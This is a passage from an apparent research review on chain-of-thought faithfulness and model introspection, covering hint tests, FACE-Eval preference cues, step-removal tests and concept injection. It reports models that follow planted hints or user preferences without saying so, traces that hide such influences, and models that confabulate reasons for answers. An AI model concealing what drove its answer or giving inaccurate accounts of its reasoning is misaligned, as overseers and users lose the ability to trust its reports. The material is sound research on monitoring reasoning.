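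Accuracy and similarity can still improve together. When Shen and colleagues trained their model only to imitate real traces, without showing it the alternatives, its reconstructions for DeepSeek were about three percentage points less similar to the originals, and the student's MATH-500 score fell from 33.2% to 19.6%. The change in similarity was far too small to predict such a large drop in the student's score.

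The benefit to students also varies widely between experiments. Shen and colleagues reran Trace Inversion without summaries, using their own small models. The student scored 15.0% on MATH-500 before any training, 17.0% after training with DeepSeek's responses, and 13.4% after training with GLM's.

### When the model has seen the answer

Lee and colleagues tested how seeing the answer affects the reasoning a model writes. They had Qwen3-8B write one set of traces for 935 mathematics problems from the problems alone. For a second set on the same problems, they also gave it the correct answers and asked for reasoning that arrives at them, much as in STaR's rationalisation step. They kept only traces that ended in the right answer and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

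The copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, almost the same as the original model's 95.2%, while the copy trained on traces written with the answer scored 78.9%. On harder problems from the AIME competition, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%. The traces written with the answer were shorter, but length doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers cut the other traces to the same length, the copy trained on them still scored 95.0%.

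Most of the drop in the student's score came from telling the model to work towards the answer. When the model could see the answer but had to derive it before stating it, the student scored 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, the student scored 93.7% and 94.3%.

The correct answer also appeared earlier in traces written with the answer visible. It was in the first fifth of 47.4% of them, compared with 26.6% of traces written without it. Students trained on the answer-visible traces where the answer appeared early scored 64.2%, while students trained on the rest scored 86.2%. The difficulty of the problems accounts for little of this difference, because students trained on traces written without the answer for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%.

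One model wrote both sets of traces for the same problems, and every trace reached the correct answer. Checking the final answer therefore can't show whether the model solved the problem itself or justified a solution it had been given. This also applies when someone asks a model to reconstruct its own reasoning, because a model explaining its own answer doesn't necessarily reason as it does when solving a problem.

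Knowing the answer doesn't have to distort a reconstruction in this way. Generating many traces without the answer and keeping the ones that reach it gives a fair sample of what the model writes when it gets that answer. Zhang's and Shen's inversion models learned from traces that other models had written without seeing the answer, which may be why their reconstructions helped students. Lee's student was also much stronger to begin with, so poor training material could do it more harm.

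An answer that appears early in a trace is only weak evidence that the trace is a rationalisation, because more than a quarter of the traces written without access to the answer also contained it in their first fifth.

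## Does the reasoning a model writes before answering show how it got there?

Someone who has the model's real trace doesn't need to reconstruct it, but the trace may still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Researchers check this in two main ways. In a hint test, they add something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then see whether the trace mentions it. In a step-removal test, they delete or change part of the trace and see whether the answer changes.

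Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for research on this question. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts, such as an expert's supposed opinion. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut short Claude models' reasoning, added mistakes to it or reworded it. The answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

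### Planting a hint

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question with four options. Young then picked a wrong option at random, added a hint that pointed to it, and asked the question again. If a model switched from C to the hinted B, for example, Young counted the hint as an influence. Another model read the trace and judged whether it acknowledged the hint.

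Cases where the model kept its first answer don't count, since they show no sign that the hint had an effect. The result is the share of influential hints that the traces acknowledge. Papers usually call this the faithfulness rate, but "acknowledgement rate" is more accurate because it measures completeness for only one known influence.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. According to Young's account of the paper, traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) led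 models to exploit hints more often, but their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young tested the same six categories of hint in 41,832 runs on 498 questions, 300 from a general-knowledge test and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions. The five hints that added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, which Young classified in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases, and three other models judged the traces in which it found none. The table shows acknowledgement rates in per cent.

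| What the hint claimed | Judged by Claude | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |
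| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to point out ethical violations. Young also cites a smaller study by Cornish and Rogers that found an even sharper contrast on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

By Claude's judgement, the rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did not predict its rate well. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion weights, but had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

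The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. A trace can mention that a professor favours B, include a statement that the model will work the problem out independently, and then arrive at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. A judge looking for reliance on the hint may not, because the answer is presented as the model's own work. Such cases probably account for much of the gap between 97.3% and 53.9%.

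Results from different studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the company hosting the model may have updated it.

Some of the reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may also be accurate. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, so a model that gave B and C similar probabilities might have switched from C to B even without the hint. Young reduced this risk by using greedy decoding (a temperature of zero). But adding any text to a prompt, even irrelevant text, can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

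### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

Young also searched the traces and the final answers for words such as "professor" and "grader". On average, about 87.5% of the traces contained such words, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. The gap varied greatly between models.

| Model | Hint words in the trace (%) | Hint words in the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3 | 79.9 |
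| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |

A user who saw only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers in these cases would find no sign of the hint, although the trace nearly always contained one.

Young interprets the gap as suppression, meaning the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically keep it out of their answers. The data don't establish this, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer. A reply consisting of the letter B would be acceptable, and it would leave out the hint along with any other reasoning. A better test of suppression would include only answers that give reasons and count how many leave out the hint.

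The keyword search is also cruder than the other two methods, as Young acknowledges. It can't distinguish a trace in which the model follows the professor from one in which the model mentions the professor and disagrees. The 87.5% is therefore best read as the share of traces that contain evidence of the hint, not the share in which the model admits to following it.

### Preferences in emails and notes

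In a typical hint test, the hint is in the user's message. But many models now work as agents, using tools to search files, read email or look up stored notes, and the results become part of the text they work from. Those results can also influence the answer, and the influence may be much less obvious than a professor's opinion.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for this situation called FACE-Eval. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the prompt contains evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. The evidence is either a short summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model must infer the preference. It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The researchers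 wrote the tool call into the conversation themselves so the text could be identical in both places.

The full set has 5,000 prompts with such cues and 100 without. Besides politics, it covers ethics, equality, trust in authorities and level of expertise. Gema and colleagues gave the prompts to 15 open-weight models and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the traces and the answers separately.

Their standard for acknowledgement is stricter than a mention. The trace has to state an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. A trace that notes the user's conservative views once and then argues for a conservative position doesn't qualify. The main measure is how often a model follows the preference without stating this intention:

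unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose traces state the intention)

If half the answers follow the cue, and the intention to follow it appears in the trace for 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the cue without that intention appearing in the trace.

All 15 models stated the intention less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. They adopted the preference without stating it 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the cue came from a tool.

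These figures may include many answers that matched the cue by chance. Every scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that ignored the cue but took a side would still match it about half the time. Across the four combinations of place and form, 43% to 58% of answers followed the cue. The researchers excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue. This should reduce the problem, but a model with a mild leaning could still pass the filter. When an answer matches the cue by chance, a trace that doesn't mention tailoring is accurate. If models are less influenced by material from tools, a larger share of the matches there will be coincidences, and the traces will look less complete than they are.

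Gema and colleagues also told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. With these instructions, the gap in unstated adoption between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In the three Qwen models, it narrowed mainly because unstated adoption rose for cues in the user's message, so the smaller gap was not really an improvement. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

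Another experiment found that the trace added little for a monitor that already had the answer. The monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the conversations and scored how far each answer seemed tailored to a preference. The researchers measured its success by the chance that it would score a randomly chosen answer that followed a cue higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't. That chance is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. With the prompt, trace and answer, the monitor reached 0.71 to 0.73. Without the trace, it did 0.01 to 0.02 worse for cues in the user's message, and there was no clear difference for cues from tools.

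The monitor could compare the emails and the answer directly. Coincidental matches would also have limited its score, since a trace can't reveal tailoring that didn't happen. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, benefited slightly more from the trace, by 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition. Even so, the trace added little to what the monitor could infer from the prompt and the answer.

### Removing steps from a trace

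In a step-removal test, the researcher gives the model the question again with an edited version of its reasoning and compares the new answer with the original one. The test doesn't require a planted influence.

Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, looked for the minimal core of a trace, the smallest part that still leads to the same answer. Finding it exactly would mean testing every combination of steps, and a ten-step trace has 1,024 of them, so they used a shortcut. Starting with the full trace, they tried deleting each step in turn. Of the deletions that left the answer unchanged, they made the one that seemed to do the least harm, then repeated the process until no more steps could be deleted. The result may not be the smallest possible core, but every step in it is needed.

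One study tested four models on six sets of problems in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. The researchers removed 46% of the reasoning steps on average, and the models still gave their original answer in 86% of cases. With 40% of the steps removed, models kept their answer 84% of the time when the researchers chose the steps carefully and 57% of the time when they chose them at random. Some steps therefore matter much more than others. By one measure, the three most important steps accounted for 65% of the total effect of removing steps one at a time.

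The 86% is puzzling because the procedure deletes a step only if the answer stays the same, so the final core should preserve the answer every time. Random variation between runs might explain some of the difference. Until someone explains the rest, it is safer to say that nearly half the steps were often removable than to treat both figures as exact.

The traces were also short: the researchers asked for numbered steps and got about ten per problem, while the DeepSeek-R1 traces that Zhang and colleagues tried to reconstruct averaged more than 6,000 tokens. OpenAI hides GPT-5's raw trace, so its steps must have come from the visible reply. A long trace full of false starts might contain far more removable text, or its parts might depend on each other in ways that the steps in a short list don't.

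In a second study, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and found that the effect differed greatly between models. On five of six tasks, this changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini in 74% to 88% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was never above 15%. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks leads models to use the steps they write, while the steps most other models write have little effect on their answers.

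Their results on sentiment cast doubt on this. The task was to label a film review as positive or negative, so a guess would match the original answer about half the time. Yet when o4-mini received just one sentence of its reasoning, it gave the original answer in only 1.6% of cases. Misreading reviews seems unlikely to explain a rate this low. More likely, many replies contained no usable label. If the test counted those as changed answers, it would greatly overstate how much each sentence mattered. OpenAI also hides o4-mini's trace, so here too the researchers must have edited the visible explanation.

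### Why a removable step may still have been used

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 and writes:

1. 17 × 20 = 340  
2. 17 × 4 = 68  
3. 340 + 68 = 408  
4. Check: 17 × 25 − 17 = 408

Deleting line 1 or line 2 changes nothing, because line 3 repeats the 340 and the 68. Line 3 and the check both contain 408, so if either is deleted, the model can read 408 from the other. Any one line can therefore be removed without changing the answer, even though the model may have used the first three to get it.

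The problem is that the researcher edits the trace after it is finished. When the model wrote line 3, it could read 340 and 68 from the lines above, but by the time of the test, line 3 already contains both numbers. A search for the minimal core could delete the first three lines and keep only the check, which supports 408 but played no part in finding it, because the model wrote it after it already had the answer.

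Dead ends have a similar effect. If a model tries a method that fails and then switches to another, the failed attempt explains the switch. But once the trace contains the successful method, deleting the failed attempt probably won't change the answer.

Models can also redo missing steps. If 68 appeared only in line 2 and that line were removed, a model could still multiply 17 by 4 without writing anything down. This would show that it didn't need the line, but it might still have used the line in the original run.

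Chowdhury and Manocha recognise part of this problem. They note that interchangeable steps may each look unimportant even if the answer depends on having at least one of them, and they don't claim to recover the model's internal computation. Their results also depend on what counts as a change. When they required the model's probabilities for the possible answers to stay nearly the same, the removable share fell from 46% to 34%. Removing some steps therefore left the answer unchanged but affected how confident the model was in it.

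Deleting the step and everything after it, as in the experiment on sums, avoids some of these difficulties. In the multiplication example, the model would have to find a new way from "17 × 20 = 340" to the answer. This tests whether the model needed the rest of the trace, but a model that reaches 408 again may have taken another route.

Changing a step can also give an ambiguous result. Suppose the researcher changes the 68 in line 2 to 78 and removes the lines below. If the model then answers 418, it clearly used the altered number. If it answers 408, it may have ignored line 2, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The test of replacing a statement with its opposite, which Barez and colleagues propose, has the same weakness, since a model may recognise that the new statement is false.

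A changed answer is stronger evidence, but it also needs a comparison. Deleting a sentence can leave the text disjointed, and the model may respond to that rather than to the missing content. Researchers can check by making an equally disruptive edit to a part of the trace that shouldn't affect the answer.

### Unfaithful or incomplete?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues argue that a trace can be useful for communication and for monitoring a model, but that nobody should rely on it alone as an explanation. They want researchers to verify traces with causal tests and evidence from inside the model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that the case against traces rests too heavily on hint tests. They argue that a network combines many influences at once, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave some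 out. A trace that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

They first ran a hint test on three small models from Meta and Google. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the traces failed. They then ran two other tests on the traces that failed. In the first, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the traces behind those answers had mattered. In the second, they trained the model to forget one step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed when it wrote no trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This standard is lenient because one such step is enough for the whole trace to count as faithful.

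Both tests show that a trace can affect the answer even when it doesn't include the hint. But a trace that affects the answer could still be misleading, so the tests don't establish whether it is accurate.

Zaman and Srivastava then tested whether the omissions were due to chance. They generated 128 traces per question and estimated how often at least one trace in a group of k would mention the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 90% for groups of 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. They interpret the increase with k as a sign that the hint had shaped the reasoning all along, and that any single trace might leave it out.

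This inference is weak, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts whatever the cause. If each trace had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, a group of 16 would have an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of including at least one mention. Sampling more traces would not make the other 90% any more complete. Zaman and Srivastava point out that extra attempts hardly helped the small models with two other kinds of hint, which suggests that models mention some influences and not others. But this doesn't show what happened in a run whose trace left the hint out.

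The judge that looked for mentions of the hint was also unreliable. By the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the traces it flagged acknowledged the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the traces that did acknowledge it. The chance of at least one false alarm also rises with the number of traces per group. The researchers' conclusions held when they repeated the two tests on deleted and forgotten reasoning using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, but this check didn't cover the experiment with repeated attempts.

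The effort settings in FACE-Eval give better evidence than repeated attempts on whether longer traces are more complete. When Gema and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from medium to high, its traces became about six times as long, and unstated adoption fell by between 5 and 12 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear decrease, but its traces grew by at most half. Longer traces also give the judge more text in which to find a statement of intent. Length may make a particular model's traces more complete, but it doesn't explain the differences between models. In Young's study, the model with the longest traces, OLMo-3-7B-Think, acknowledged only 56.9% of hints, while GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% with traces about a quarter as long.

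### Separating the hint from the trace

Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning trace.

The researchers start with the question and the trace that the model wrote without a hint, and record the probability of the hinted answer. They then add the hint but keep the old trace. Any increase is the direct effect. Next they take the hint away again and replace the old trace with the one that the model wrote after seeing the hint. Any increase is now the indirect effect, because the hint can only have acted through the trace:

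direct effect = p(question with hint, old trace) − p(question, old trace)

indirect effect = p(question, new trace) − p(question, old trace)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% at first, 25% when the researchers add only the hint, and 60% when they swap only the traces. The direct effect is 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 50, so most of the hint's influence passes through the trace.

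The researchers applied this to traces that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, which gave away the answer, and the indirect effect with a subtler hint that marked the suggested option with black squares. Results for larger models were more mixed. With the metadata hint, Qwen-3-32B's traces made the hinted answer less likely.

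These results suggest that the traces influenced the answers and weren't just written after the model had settled on them. But that doesn't make the traces good explanations. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to collect arguments for B, and those arguments then lead it to answer B. The trace contributed to the answer, but it is also a rationalisation of the professor's view, because it omits why the model argued for B and not C.

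A trace that only lists the arguments is incomplete. It is unfaithful if it also includes the claim that the model weighed all the options impartially, because that claim is false. A hint test can't distinguish these cases, because it records only that the hint is missing from the trace. Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that a missing hint doesn't prove unfaithfulness.

The distinction may not matter much to many readers. In these tests, the model gave a different answer without the hint, so the hint probably decided the outcome. A trace that omits the hint would mislead anyone who used it to predict the model's answer without the hint.

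### Tasks that need the trace

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised another objection in August 2025. It argued that traces are more informative when a task requires written reasoning. A hint such as "the answer is B" is so easy to use that a model doesn't have to write anything about it. Most hint tests use hints like this, so they may underestimate how much a trace reveals about harder reasoning.

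The hint could instead say that the number of the correct option is the remainder when the sum of 32 numbers is divided by four. Llama-3.1-8B could rarely add 32 numbers without writing out the steps, so it would have to do the addition in its trace to benefit from the hint. Even if the model never mentioned a hint, a reader would see it adding numbers unrelated to the question.

This argument relies on the limit Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for how long a chain of computation can be without passing through text. Gema and colleagues accept that the argument may apply to their results. They note that adapting an answer to someone's politics may take very little reasoning, so the models may have used the trace as an optional report rather than to work out their answers. They expect results could differ on tasks where using the cue takes a long series of steps.

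The minimal cores fit this view. Chowdhury and Manocha could remove 58% of the steps on easy problems but only 34% on hard ones, so more of the written reasoning seems to be necessary when the problem is difficult.

FACE-Eval shows that a little extra difficulty isn't enough to make models write their reasoning down. Inferring a preference from a pile of emails takes more work than reading a summary of it, yet the models stated their intention less often with the emails. The inference was probably still short enough to make without writing it down. In a separate exercise, all 11 models tested identified the preference from the material more than 80% of the time. METR's argument applies only when the work exceeds what a model can do internally. That limit differs between models and may be higher in some of the newest, such as GPT-6 Astra.

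Even when a task is hard enough that a model has to write out its reasoning, the text can leave out something that influenced the model. A model may need to write out a long proof, but choosing which approach to try first doesn't take a long calculation. If a remark in the prompt made the model choose that approach, the trace could contain every step of the proof and still not mention the remark.

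## Can a model explain its answer after giving it?

When a trace leaves out an influence, or the provider hides the trace, a user can still ask the model, "Why did you say that?" The software adds this question to the end of the conversation and runs the network on the whole text, one token at a time, as it did for the answer. The model writes a likely continuation of a conversation in which someone has asked for reasons, without looking up any record of how the answer was produced.

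Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons a model gives for its answer aren't really an explanation. An explanation of how a model produced an output has to draw on facts about that process, such as the training data, the weights or the activations (the numbers inside the network during the run). If the model can't use those facts when it writes its reasons, the reasons can't reflect them. The argument also applies when one prompt asks for both the answer and the reasons. The request may change the answer, but the reasons are still predicted text. Sarkar calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

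Sarkar illustrates the harm with two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, treating its second output as evidence about the first. It replied that the cases were real and that legal databases contained them.

Sarkar thinks such text can still be useful. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula usually wants to know what the formula does, not how the network came up with it. The user can check an explanation of the formula against the formula itself.

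The argument depends on Sarkar's assumption that the model can't use any information about how it produced the answer. Whether that is true depends on what remains of the earlier computation.

### What remains of the earlier run

When a standard chat model explains an earlier answer, it has access to internal results from its original computation that an outsider with only the text doesn't have. The network carries nothing over from one request to the next except through the text. But its internal state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so a later question can't change the results stored for the original question and answer. If the software has deleted those results, it can compute them again from the same text, apart from small rounding differences.

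Reading stored results is different from replaying the original run. Only higher layers can read a given layer's result, so if the network reached a conclusion near the top of the stack, only the last few layers of the new pass can use it. This leaves little computation for interpreting the conclusion and putting it into words.

| Part of the earlier run | Can the model use it when it explains? |
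|---|---|
| Text of the question and answer | Yes |
| Results stored at each layer | Yes, but only in higher layers |
| Final state and token probabilities | No, only the chosen token remains |
| Random choices between tokens | No |
| Hidden reasoning trace | Only if the software keeps it in the conversation |

For reasoning models, the hidden trace matters most. OpenAI's format guide for gpt-oss tells developers to drop the trace after the final answer, except when the model is still using tools. Practice varies between providers and models. Without the trace, the model's input contains the question followed directly by the answer. The stored results for the answer also change, because the software has to recompute them without the trace they originally depended on.

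A model explaining an answer it has already given is in much the same position as the models that reconstruct reasoning from a question and an answer. Because it is the same network that gave the answer, its guess may be closer to what it usually does. But it can see the answer, and Lee and colleagues found that this changes the reasoning a model writes.

### Testing whether models use their earlier states

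A model may have access to its earlier states but not use them when it explains itself. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing the states directly. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Adding this pattern to the model's activations later, a technique called concept injection, makes the model behave partly as if it were processing that word, even though the text is the same.

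In one experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and identified the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could reveal the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. Injection didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

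Another experiment is closer to asking a model why it said something. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted a random word as the model's reply. When Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word, it usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected that word's activation pattern at the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no similar effect.

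The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model's verdict must have depended on its internal states from before the reply. This is good evidence that a model can go by more than what it wrote. But the experiment also gives a reason to distrust the model's explanations, because after accepting a word it had never chosen, it made up a reason for choosing it.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to change when the internal state changes. The model also must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and it must register the state internally before describing it. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition.

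Other researchers have questioned what these reports show. Hahami and colleagues found that injection partly works by making models more likely to answer "yes", and Singh and colleagues argue that the results could come from a general ability to detect anomalies. Zou, Sun and colleagues therefore designed a task that can't be solved by saying "yes" (*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, 2026). They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and the model had to immediately name the position or answer "none".

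Three small open-weight models named the right position in 44%, 54% and 66% of trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, compared with 10% for guessing. Without an injection, they correctly answered "none" between 63% and 89% of the time. These scores are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen concepts, because Zou and colleagues tuned the injections for accuracy and kept the 300 concepts that each model located best.

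They also found that different parts of the network control whether a model reports a change and which position it names. One or two attention heads, the components that move information between positions, helped select the position in a later layer, while 32 earlier heads influenced whether the model reported anything at all. When the researchers reset the earlier heads to their normal values, the models more often answered "none", even if the later heads still had the location. A model can therefore have information about its own state and still report no change.

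*Latent Introspection* (2026) also describes the signal as hidden. It reports recovering up to 1.66 bits about which concept had been injected, slightly more than is needed to identify one of three equally likely concepts.

All of these experiments plant a strong signal that doesn't belong in the text. Explaining an ordinary answer may be much harder, because the model would have to pick out which of its many normal states determined it.

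### How Claude explained adding 36 and 59

Barez and colleagues recount an example of an ordinary answer from a 2025 Anthropic study. The Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs, which map how features inside a network influence one another, to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The network used parallel paths, one of which estimated the rough size of the total while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these paths produced the answer, 95.

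The model's explanation describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which correctly gives 95, but the researchers found a different method inside the network.

The results from both paths were still available when the model wrote its explanation, so missing information probably doesn't fully explain the mistake. The model's training data probably contains many explanations of addition by carrying and very few that describe parallel paths. Training also rarely rewards a model for describing its own computation accurately, because the people who judge its explanations can't see how it computed the answer.

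### The same problem in people

People also give reasons that don't match the causes of their behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, presents evidence of this, and researchers who study model introspection often draw on it. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

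Nisbett and Wilson also asked other people to guess what would influence someone in situations like these. These guesses were often similar to the participants' explanations. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants were often relying on common beliefs about what affects people rather than observing their own thinking.

The analogy with people has limits, because people do remember some of their thoughts, and similar mistakes can have different causes in people and networks. Comparing a model's account of itself with an outsider's is still a useful test. If the model's account is no better, there is no reason to think it comes from introspection.

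### Comparing a model with an outsider

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, calls the idea behind this test the privileged access hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model with the right prompt or training can use information about its own computation that nobody could reliably infer from its behaviour.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts and a second model to predict the first model's responses. The first model's predictions were better. Song and colleagues later objected that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and a model is most similar to itself. Lindsey accepts that models are better at predicting themselves, but attributes this to concepts they have learned and not to any awareness of their own processing.

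In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict how changes to Qwen3-8B's internal state or prompt would affect its output. In one task, they gave Qwen3-8B the start of a sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", and replaced part of its internal state with the state from a sentence about Rome. The explaining model had to predict whether the next word would change, and to what. In another task, Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question that included a hint, and the explaining model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The table shows the percentage of predictions that got both parts right.

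| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Changing an internal state | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after the same training | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases. Removing it actually changed the answer in about half, because the researchers had chosen the questions to produce that rate. A user who asked an ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B whether a hint had affected its answer would therefore nearly always be told that it hadn't.

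The trained model's advantage with hints, about 25 percentage points, could come from recomputing the answer rather than remembering or inspecting the original run. Qwen3-8B could work out the answer again without the hint and compare it with the answer it gave, while Llama would have to predict what Qwen would answer. Recomputation can help show whether the hint mattered, but not how it led to the answer.

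A third task supports the objection from similarity. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B represent. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, but an older Llama model and a further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B each scored about 77. Closely related models can apparently describe these features as well as Llama-3.1-8B can.

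### Do explanations follow the model when it changes?

Researchers can also test for a link between a model's behaviour and its explanations by letting the behaviour change. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how removing part of the prompt would change its answers. The correct predictions in the training data described the model as it was before this training. The training also penalised changes in the model's ordinary answers, but some of them changed anyway.

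When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time for multiple-choice hints, 82% for moral judgements about people's stories, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. If the model had only memorised facts about its old behaviour, its explanations should have fitted the old behaviour better, as they did without the penalty.

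The researchers then copied internal states from one prompt to another. Copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the model uses some of the same computation for both. Some correlation is expected because the answer and the explanation both depend on the same question. Even in the model trained without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53. The higher figure is still reasonable evidence that training can connect explanations to the computation that produces the answers.

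It is less clear that this works outside such simple tests. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the original names seem to have caused the mistake.

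Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the effects of edits. They trained one version of each model on its own behaviour and another version on the other model's behaviour. Both models improved, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it after the same training. In a separate comparison, trained versions of Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation alone.

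Li and colleagues found a large advantage with almost the same two models, so the difference may come from the task. Working out a multiple-choice answer again without a hint takes little computation. Predicting how an edit would affect a long response is harder, and a model may not be able to do it without writing the response. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports another negative result. Models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their choices are) than at predicting that of other models.

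### Predicting answers to altered questions

A user may care less about where an explanation comes from than about whether it helps predict what the model will do next. If a model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason, the user should expect a different diagnosis for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

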